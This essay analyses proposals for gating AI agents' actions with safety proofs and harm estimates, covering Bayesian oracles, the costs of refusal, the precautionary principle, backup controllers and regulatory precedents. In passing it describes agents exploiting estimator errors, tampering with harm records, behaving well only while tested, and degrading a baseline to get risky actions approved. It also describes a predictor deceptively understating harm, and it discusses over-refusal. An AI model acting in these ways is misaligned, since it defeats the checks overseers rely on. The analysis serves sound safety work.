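Bayesian methods may be a better way to account for the possibility that the model is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with many rival theories of the world instead of one. Each theory has a prior weight, which is how plausible it is before any data. The weight rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts what people observe.

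Suppose three theories remain, and an agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm it predicts | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Averaging the theories by weight gives a 2.8% chance of harm, which would be much too low if B or C were true. Using the most pessimistic theory gives 90%, but under that rule any far-fetched theory could block any action. Bengio and colleagues instead choose the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. Here that is B, so the gate uses B's estimate of 20%.

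This works because once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. The chosen theory therefore never predicts less harm than the true one. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually gets the largest weight if it is on the list with a weight above zero, the theories are distinct and countable, and the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. But they don't prove how long this takes. If C were true in the example, the gate would use 20% when the real chance was 90%, and nothing in its calculation would show that it had too little data.

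Real observations are rarely independent, especially when an agent's own actions affect them. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule:

1. Rank the theories by weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it.
3. Use the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

If α is 0.05, the rule keeps A and B but drops C, and the bound is again 20%. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct for every action at every time. This is because, under Bayesian updating, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ, so the true theory will probably stay on the kept list.

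This guarantee makes the rule more cautious. Suppose the designers want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05, and the true theory started with a weight of 0.1. They must choose α below 0.005. The rule then keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 90%. If the true theory had started with a weight of one in a million, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and almost any alarming theory would stay on the list. Designers need a long list of theories to have a good chance of including the true one, but a longer list leaves less weight for each theory.

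Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten slot machines, and the game ends in an explosion if a payout is too high. Over 10,000 rounds, a very small α blocked almost every choice, leaving few explosions and little reward. An α close to 1 allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a gate that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per choice, because 25 choices at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

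The theorem assumes exact weights, which nobody can calculate for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to estimate the weights, but they list the networks' errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit those errors. The data also record harm only as somebody measured it. The theory "this causes harm" and the theory "this causes a record of harm" make identical predictions until an agent tampers with the records. The cautious rule can keep both theories, so a gate might still block the first attempt at tampering.

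### Predictors trained to estimate harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict rather than to pursue goals. It would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and a gate would block the action if the estimate was too high. The paper acknowledges a problem with estimating harm in very unlikely situations. The chance of harm in a situation is the chance that both occur divided by the chance of the situation, so if the system gives the situation a probability of zero, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The paper proposes being conservative when probabilities are near zero. The problem matters most for new kinds of action, where predictions are hardest to check.

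A predictor could also be dangerous in itself, for instance if it consistently understated the harm of actions that served some hidden goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the chance that training produces such a system. They would never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Their theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

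Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The inequality is little more than arithmetic, so the result depends on the values of *R* and *C*. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because sustained deception needs many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements of either number.

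The theorem also concerns deception, and Bengio and colleagues leave honest mistakes out of scope. They define safety relative to the best conclusion from the available data, which may be false. If the data contain little about a dangerous new virus, an honest predictor could still assign it a low risk.

Their gate compares the odds of harm if the action is taken with the odds if nothing is done. The odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The gate blocks an action that raises the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an action that raised the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, because the logarithm rises by 2.3. But it would pass an action that raised the risk from 30% to 50%, because the logarithm rises by only 0.85. A rule like this therefore also needs a limit on absolute risk.

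*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. Ord and colleagues recommend the same remedy for flawed arguments. It works only to the extent that the controls fail independently.

### When nobody has a sound probability

All these methods need a probability for everything that matters, but under Knightian uncertainty nobody has a sound one. The model can then use a set of probabilities, such as the range from 0.1% to 2% for the landlord's tenants, and the proof must hold for all of them.

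Suppose a laboratory wants to work with a new microbe. Tests show that the container fails with probability at most one in 10,000, but nobody knows how likely the microbe would be to spread if it escaped. The set therefore includes every value from 0 to 1, and the proved bound on an outbreak is

1/10,000 × 1 = 1/10,000.

A gate with a limit of one in 1,000 would allow the work even though nobody knows anything about how the microbe spreads, while a limit of one in a million would block it. If the analysts had filled that gap in knowledge with a guess of 1%, the bound would have been exactly one in a million, and the work would have passed the stricter gate only because of the guess.

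Sets of probabilities are therefore most useful when some well-tested barrier limits the harm by itself. Without the container, the bound would be 1, and no gate would let the experiment through. Analysts can narrow a set with evidence, as *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* does with its list of kept theories. But that method needs a prior weight for the true theory, which is hard to justify when people may not have thought of that theory yet.

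Some people consider it a mistake to wait for well-founded numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, these estimates are the best available, and doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose the chance that a new vaccine causes a serious epidemic of side effects is between zero and one in 10,000, while withholding it leaves between a 1% and a 10% chance of a deadly outbreak. A gate with a limit of one in a million would block the vaccine, even though withholding it is more likely to lead to disaster whichever values in the two ranges are correct.

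## What should happen when no proof can be found?

Some safe actions will reach the gate without a proof, and so will some harmful ones. Under a strict proof requirement, the gate refuses them all. It could instead refer them to people, allow a smaller version of each, or allow those that other evidence supports. Whether strict refusal is the best rule depends on how many of the unproved actions are harmful, and on how bad it is to block a safe action or allow a harmful one.

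### When refusing costs less

Let *p* be the chance that an unproved action is harmful, *L* the loss if the gate allows a harmful one, and *C* the cost of refusing a safe one. On average, allowing an unproved action costs *pL*, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is therefore better when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*L*.

The gate should refuse unproved actions when the odds of harm among them are greater than the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a harmful action. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 1,000 euros and a harmful action costs 1,000,000. The gate should then refuse if the odds of harm are above 1 to 1,000. If one unproved action in 100 is harmful, allowing an action costs 10,000 euros on average and refusing it costs 990, so the gate should refuse. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, allowing costs 100 euros on average and refusing costs about 1,000, so the gate should allow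 the action.

People rarely know the chance that an unproved action will cause harm to within a factor of ten. An analyst who put it at one in 300 when it was really one in 3,000 would choose the wrong rule. A gate that refuses every unproved action also makes the chance hard to learn, because nobody sees what the refused actions would have done.

The chance that an unproved action is harmful also depends on how good the provers are. Suppose one in 10,000 proposed actions is harmful, and agents find proofs for half of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, about 5,000 safe ones and the harmful one lack a proof. The odds of harm are 1 to 5,000, so the gate should allow unproved actions. If agents find proofs for 95% of the safe actions, only about 500 safe ones lack a proof, the odds rise to 1 to 500, and the gate should refuse. Better provers strengthen the case for refusal, as long as the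 world model is good enough for safe actions to have proofs.

Attackers strengthen it too. If they learn that the gate allows unproved actions, they will send harmful ones without proofs, and *p* will rise above any earlier measurement.

The next table gives the average cost in euros of four rules for the same *C* and *L*, assuming that a human reviewer costs 100 euros per action, stops 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. It also assumes that carrying out a tenth of an action brings a tenth of the benefit and risks a tenth of the loss.

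| Rule | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,000 | 999 | 990 |
| Refer to a reviewer | 210 | 300 | 1,199 |
| Allow a tenth of it | 910 | 999 | 1,891 |
| Allow all of it | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Referring unproved actions to a human reviewer costs least when between about one in 4,500 and one in 126 of them are harmful. This holds only if reviewers can tell harmful actions from safe ones. A reviewer who approves everything adds 100 euros in cost and prevents no harm, and an action that a prover can't prove safe may well be hard for a person to judge too. Ciliberto and colleagues note that asking a person to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating to an agent. Referring only the unproved actions is more practical if there are few of them.

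In this table, allowing a tenth of the action never gives the lowest loss, because its loss always falls between those of refusing the action and allowing all of it. A smaller action is more worthwhile if the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, if the smaller version has a proof of safety, or if people learn something from trying it.

Other evidence, such as tests or an assurance case, changes the estimated odds of harm. Suppose those odds are 1 to 500, and the action passes a test that all safe actions pass but only a tenth of harmful ones do. The odds fall to 1 to 5,000, and the gate should allow the action. But if the agent recognises the test and behaves well until it ends, harmful actions pass as often as safe ones, and the odds stay at 1 to 500.

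### When refusal does the damage

In an emergency, refusing a necessary action can cost far more than 1,000 euros. On 14 August 2003, power lines in northern Ohio began to fail. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented a wider blackout. The amount needed was growing quickly, and nobody made the cut. At 16:06 the failures began to spread out of control, and within seven minutes they had reached much of the north-eastern United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concludes that the blackout was preventable.

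A gate whose specification was "no customer loses power" would have blocked operators from cutting off Cleveland. A better specification would have allowed some customers to lose power to protect the rest, but someone would still have needed a proof within minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the utility, FirstEnergy, did not understand how badly its system was deteriorating. FirstEnergy could therefore hardly have supplied the description of the grid's current state that a proof would have had to start from.

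Other emergencies allow only seconds, so a gate that spends a minute searching for a proof has in effect blocked the action. For example, European rules require the first automatic response to a change in grid frequency to begin within 2 seconds and reach full strength within 30, according to FAU (2025), a German university's analysis of the Iberian blackout.

Engineers can prove an emergency response safe in advance, as the Airlock's designers do with its control steps, so that it is ready when the operator needs it. For example, they could prove once that cutting power to a particular block of customers whenever the frequency falls below a set level will keep the grid within its limits. But this works only if the engineers foresaw the kind of emergency that occurs. In Spain, the automatic cuts that were meant to restore the frequency may have made the overvoltage worse.

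A moving car shows even more clearly that blocking a command does not necessarily prevent harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe. If a gate rejects every command for five seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 100 metres with no steering.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

The specification could instead limit the risk relative to doing nothing, as Ammann suggests. One way to write this for an action *a* is

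P(harm | *a*) − P(harm | nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose a grid operator faces a 40% chance of a regional blackout if it waits and a 5% chance if it cuts off one district. A gate with an absolute limit of 1% would block the cut and leave the risk at 40%. The relative specification allows the cut, which lowers the risk by 35 percentage points.

It would also allow a nearly useless action that left the risk at 39%. To avoid this, the gate would have to compare the proposal with the best available alternative, which someone would have to find.

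"Doing nothing" is as ambiguous for a moving car as it is for the landlord. For a car entering a bend, it could mean holding the wheel and speed steady, letting go of the controls, or braking to a stop. If the baseline is holding steady, which takes the car off the road, almost any manoeuvre looks safe by comparison. If the baseline is a careful stop, ordinary driving may look like an unacceptable extra risk. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a manoeuvre counts as safe before anyone attempts a proof.

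The designers must also choose when the comparison begins. If it restarts with each action, a hundred actions that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk can add 10 points in total without breaking a limit of 0.1. An agent could even let the grid deteriorate until waiting was so dangerous that risky repairs would be approved. Fixing the baseline at the moment someone switched the agent on prevents both problems. But a car an hour into a journey would then be compared with a car that never left the garage, which doesn't help in deciding whether to brake. A grid would be compared with how it would be after a year in which the agent did nothing and everyone else adapted, which nobody can model reliably.

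### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in environmental policy. The weak form of the precautionary principle, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. Strong forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky, as a group of scientists, officials and activists proposed in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration. A requirement to prove safety before acting is stricter still, because it accepts only a formal proof.

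*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including inaction. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. The change would cost over $200 million a year, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that this could close local water companies and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

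A gate avoids the literal contradiction because it applies only to actions that someone submits, and nobody submits inaction. But this doesn't answer Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle seems workable only because people consider some risks and neglect others. A gate that doesn't account for the risks of refusal has that neglect built into its design.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to rescue the principle with two conditions. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose the rule is to restrict anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If a laboratory wants to study a dangerous microbe out of curiosity, refusing causes no catastrophe, so refusal is consistent. But if using a vaccine and withholding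 it could each plausibly cause a catastrophe, the rule counts against both choices, so it can't justify refusing the vaccine.

Steel rejects the simpler remedy of ignoring risks below a fixed level of evidence, because the evidence for a precaution's own harms may also be above that level. For Steel, how much evidence of safety to demand depends on a value judgement about how bad needless regulation would be compared with harm. The ratio *C*/*L* expresses the same judgement as a number.

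The consistency test is useful for a gate because it requires someone to examine the refusal as well as the action. But its answers depend on what counts as a catastrophe. A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Steel applies the test to climate change. Steel classes climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people, as a catastrophe, but not an effective carbon tax, which would cost an estimated 1–3.5% of world output by 2050. The reviewer complains that Steel never defines "catastrophe", which leaves harder cases open.

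There is also a dispute about whether any such rule can be coherent. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defends an earlier theorem that no such rule can be. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, maintains objections to the theorem's assumptions but does not object to its logic.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, avoid most of Sunstein's examples by limiting the principle to ruin, meaning widespread harm from which there is no recovery. Even small risks of ruin, if taken repeatedly, eventually make ruin almost certain. For local harms, such as a bad drug or an accident at one power plant, they would weigh costs and benefits as usual. To the objection that precaution would keep everyone at home, they reply that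 one person's death crossing the road does not endanger humanity.

Taleb and colleagues treat the loss from ruin as infinite. The threshold *C*/*L* is then zero, so refusing is better whenever the chance of harm is above zero. But this works only if refusing carries no chance of ruin. If both choices could end in ruin, both expected losses are infinite and the comparison gives no answer, so Sunstein's objection applies again in the cases that matter most. Taleb and colleagues would then prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, since interventions in complex systems tend to have unforeseen effects. This is a sensible presumption, but it can't show that intervening is always riskier.

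It also matters a great deal who decides which harms could be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, because they can spread uncontrollably, and exclude small amounts of nuclear power. Sunstein uses the same crops as an example of the danger of bans, because many people believe that banning them could lead to many deaths.

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable". If an action has no proof, a gate can apply this idea by allowing a shorter, smaller or more easily undone version that has one.

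### Short approvals with renewal

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for only a limited period at a time. This also makes a proof easier, because the proof has to cover only what happens in that period. When the period ends, the system must shut down or enter a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

But a system can stay safe for the whole period a proof covers and still end it unable to avoid an accident. Suppose the car that needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s is travelling at that speed, 80 metres from an obstacle. In the next two seconds it travels 40 metres and hits nothing, so a proof that it is safe for two seconds is valid. It is then 40 metres from the obstacle and can no longer stop in time. The proof should therefore also show that the car ends the period at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

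Slow harms are harder to include in the specification. If a chemical causes cancer after 20 years, a yearly proof that nobody will fall ill that year can be valid 19 times in a row. The specification would have to limit exposure as well as illness, which requires someone to already suspect the chemical.

### Reversible steps and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible action should face a stricter test than a reversible one, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. Taking an irreversible action now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value."

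Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam worth 100 million euros if it builds now, or 90 million if it builds next year. By next year, biologists will know whether the valley contains a plant that makes it worth 200 million unflooded. The chance is 40%, and otherwise the unflooded valley is worth nothing. If the government had to choose forever today, it would build, since 100 is more than 40% of 200, which is 80. If it waits, it keeps the valley in the 40% case and builds in the other 60%, for an expected value of

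0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 90 = 134 million euros.

Waiting is worth 34 million more than building now, although the dam itself loses 10 million from the delay.

The argument often favours refusal, because an applicant can usually return once someone finds a proof. It fails if waiting brings no new information or itself removes options. For example, the operator in Ohio could not have cut power to Cleveland an hour later with the same effect.

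A gate could preserve option value by approving reversible steps, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. The proof would need to show only that the file can be restored, not that moving it was wise. It would not cover harm that happens before anyone notices the mistake or harm that remains after the reversal. If a hospital loses access to a patient's records for an hour, restoring them does not undo a wrong dose given in that hour. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The reviewer of Steel's book notes that Steel uses "irreversible" for damage that merely takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long.

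### Caps, and small actions that add up

Compliance with a limit on quantity is easy to prove, and such limits often reduce harm by more than they reduce the benefit. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a fall from 10 metres, which injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. Ten small releases of a pollutant, far enough apart, may likewise do much less damage than a single release of the same total amount.

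A cap does little against harm that spreads by itself. One infectious particle can start an epidemic, and one leaked password can open every account that uses it. For this reason, Taleb and colleagues consider genetically modified crops a systemic risk even in small amounts.

Caps on single actions also don't limit the combined effect of many approved actions. Suppose a river can clear 2 kilograms of a chemical a day, and fish begin to die once 30 kilograms have built up. A factory that releases 1 kilogram a day can prove that it will never harm the fish, if its model contains no other factories. If two more factories release the same amount and prove the same thing, the three together release 1 kilogram a day more than the river can clear, and the fish begin to die after 30 days. All three proofs are valid, but each relies on a model that leaves out the other two factories.

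A shared ledger would fix this. The gate could divide the river's 2 kilograms among the factories and refuse any release beyond a factory's share, much as the Airlock keeps a running total of the family's spending. But every factory must use the same ledger, and someone must know that the river clears 2 kilograms and which substances to count. Spending is easy to add up, but it is much less clear what to add up when thousands of AI agents each send a few persuasive messages to voters.

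### Backup controllers

A backup controller is a simple, verified system that takes over when nobody can vouch for the main one. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has a complex main controller, a simple backup and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. For a car, it could work as follows:

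1. The designers prove that the backup, which only brakes, can stop the car safely from a certain set of states.
2. Every tenth of a second, the monitor measures the car's speed and its distance from any obstacle.
3. It calculates the worst state that the main controller could bring about in the next tenth of a second.
4. If the backup could still stop the car from that state, the main controller stays in charge.
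5. If not, the backup takes over immediately and brakes.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the main controller can accelerate by at most 3 m/s every second. After a tenth of a second, the car could be 2 metres closer to the obstacle and moving at 20.3 m/s. With the earlier half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s every second, it would then need another 51.4 metres to stop. The total is 53.4 metres, so the monitor leaves the main controller in charge at 60 metres from the obstacle but switches to the backup at 53.

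The main controller can be an opaque neural network, because nobody has to prove anything about how it chooses its commands. Ammann lists this combination of main controller, monitor and backup among the systems the ARIA programme might certify. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the backup can have a smaller specification, such as avoiding collisions without having to reach the destination, and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. Their monitor would also check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switch to the backup before they fail. But the backup's proof depends on assumptions too, so if it assumes a dry road, it does not apply on ice.

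The design protects only against harms that the monitor can detect in time and the backup can prevent. A car that stops safely in front of an obstacle may still block an ambulance. Someone could also trigger the backup on purpose by throwing a cardboard box into the road.

Above all, the design needs a safe state to return to. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its backup has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land. A backup for the landlord's agent could freeze all rents at today's level, but it couldn't return tenants to flats that other people have since rented.

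## Do existing laws and approval procedures demand proof?

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants require applicants to supply evidence of safety before approval, but none requires a formal proof. Supporters of a proof requirement often cite these industries as precedents.

### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress introduced safety review in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, companies have also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, so it may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects.

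The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. Each must give a result that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. Half of those lucky results would make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both.

The evidence about rare side effects is much weaker. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them dies from it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will die. This is why the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, after a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

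FDA approval covers a drug, not each prescription, and doctors may legally prescribe the drug for uses that the FDA never reviewed. The rules for clinical trials come closer to requiring review of a single action. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. The evidence at that stage comes mostly from laboratory and animal tests, and the first trial usually involves only a few dozen people.

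### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers must show that a failure that could destroy a large airliner is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low for software by testing, so regulators accept evidence of how carefully the maker developed it.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels according to what a failure could do, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophe). Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. For example, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

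At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. Three tests are enough: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up. For a decision with ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough, so even the strictest level can leave most of the 1,024 combinations untested.

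A supplement called DO-333 allows, but does not require, the maker to replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. A maker that uses proofs has to show that the proof method is sound and justify its assumptions. Some tests on the real computer remain compulsory, because a proof about code may rely on wrong assumptions about the hardware. Airbus used proofs in place of some low-level tests on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

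Meeting either standard cannot establish that the requirements are right. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that the code met them would have been valid.

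At least one certification scheme requires formal proof. At the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international scheme for secure computer products, developers must prove that a formal model of the product can't reach an insecure state. The proof concerns the product's own security and doesn't limit what the owner can do with the product.

### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there is "reasonable assurance" of public safety. The company uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to analyse a list of accidents that the plant must withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe. Inspectors also check how the plant is built and run.

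The commission added numerical goals in 1986. Under one of them, the possibility of a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the added risk should be no more than about 5 in 10 million a year. This is a policy goal rather than a legal condition for each licence. Operators estimate the risk with the same kind of analysis that has underestimated accidents in the past.

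*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, overstates the nuclear precedent. It argues that regulators can set a safety threshold before anyone knows how to meet it, citing a requirement that nuclear operators prove extremely low failure probabilities before they start. But in the United States, roughly 100 reactors were already running when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals.

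British law puts a heavier burden on the operator, who must reduce risks as far as "reasonably practicable". If prosecutors allege a breach, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The legal standard for this proof is only that the claim is more likely true than false. British regulators also use numerical targets. Nobody outside a site should face more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying from an accident there, and the objective is one in a million.

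Nuclear rules come closer than drug approval to governing single actions. An American nuclear plant can change its equipment or procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only if its engineers find that the change meets none of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The engineers' written evaluation serves as a check before the change, as a proof would, but it relies on their judgement.

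### Assurance cases and their main weakness

British nuclear operators present their evidence as an assurance case. Offshore oil companies have had to do the same since the 1990s, following an inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

An assurance case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Suppose a laboratory claims that a microbe won't escape during normal work. It could support this with three smaller claims:

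- The two doors never open together. A formal proof about the door controller supports this.
- The air filters trap the microbe. Tests support this.
- Staff follow the cleaning procedure. Training records and inspections support this.

The laboratory must also argue that these three claims together are enough. Even if all three are true, they are not enough if the microbe can survive in waste water. A proof can be the best evidence in the case without showing whether the microbe could escape through the drains.

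Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they look for ways the system could be dangerous.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the standard example. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case, completed about a year earlier, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

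A formal proof is less exposed to this bias, because a proof checker gives the same answer whatever result people want. But people still choose the world model and the specification, and someone who expects the action to be safe may leave out the outcome that would have blocked it. An independent reviewer paid to find such omissions would be useful with or without a formal proof.

### AI laws as of December 2026

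None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a formal proof of safety.

| Rule | Dates | Main duties | Type of demand | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Manage risks, test and document before sale | Evidence, which the provider often assesses itself | AI systems |
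| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports; report serious incidents | Disclosure | Developers and their models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Disclosure | Developers and their models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit | Disclosure and audit | Developers and their models |
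| White House accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary audit | Companies |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the approval procedures for drugs and aircraft. Its high-risk category includes software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or controls safety equipment in transport, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The landlord's rent-setting agent would probably fall outside that category.

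Under the European Commission's text of Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a high-risk system and reduce them as far as technically feasible. It must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't set a numerical limit. Two providers of similar software could therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten and both judge the remaining risk acceptable.

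The provider of a high-risk AI system often judges alone whether the system meets the legal requirements. In the original 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 43*, biometric systems are the only listed uses that might need an outside assessor. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

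These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the act, so the standards will largely determine what counts as enough evidence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. If regulators and industry need more than three years to agree on how to document risk management, agreeing on formal specifications of harm would probably take much longer.

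The act does require approval for individual actions in one case. Police generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority each time they want to use live facial recognition in a public place. They must show that the use is necessary and proportionate, which takes a legal argument rather than a formal proof. If the need is urgent, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours, an exception that a strict proof requirement would not allow.

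California chose disclosure after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach". A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the other main duties, including publishing a report before releasing a new model and sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office. The developer must follow its framework but writes it itself, and no official has to approve the model.

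New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the RAISE Act to SB 53 because the version legislators had passed barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that takes effect in January follows California's model instead. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

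Illinois has gone furthest of the three states. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and, as Wilson Sonsini notes, give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. This is a useful check on whether a company does what it promised. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons and to release the model if fewer than 5% of its answers are dangerous. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests and that 4% of the answers were dangerous, but doesn't have to judge whether 4% is safe enough.

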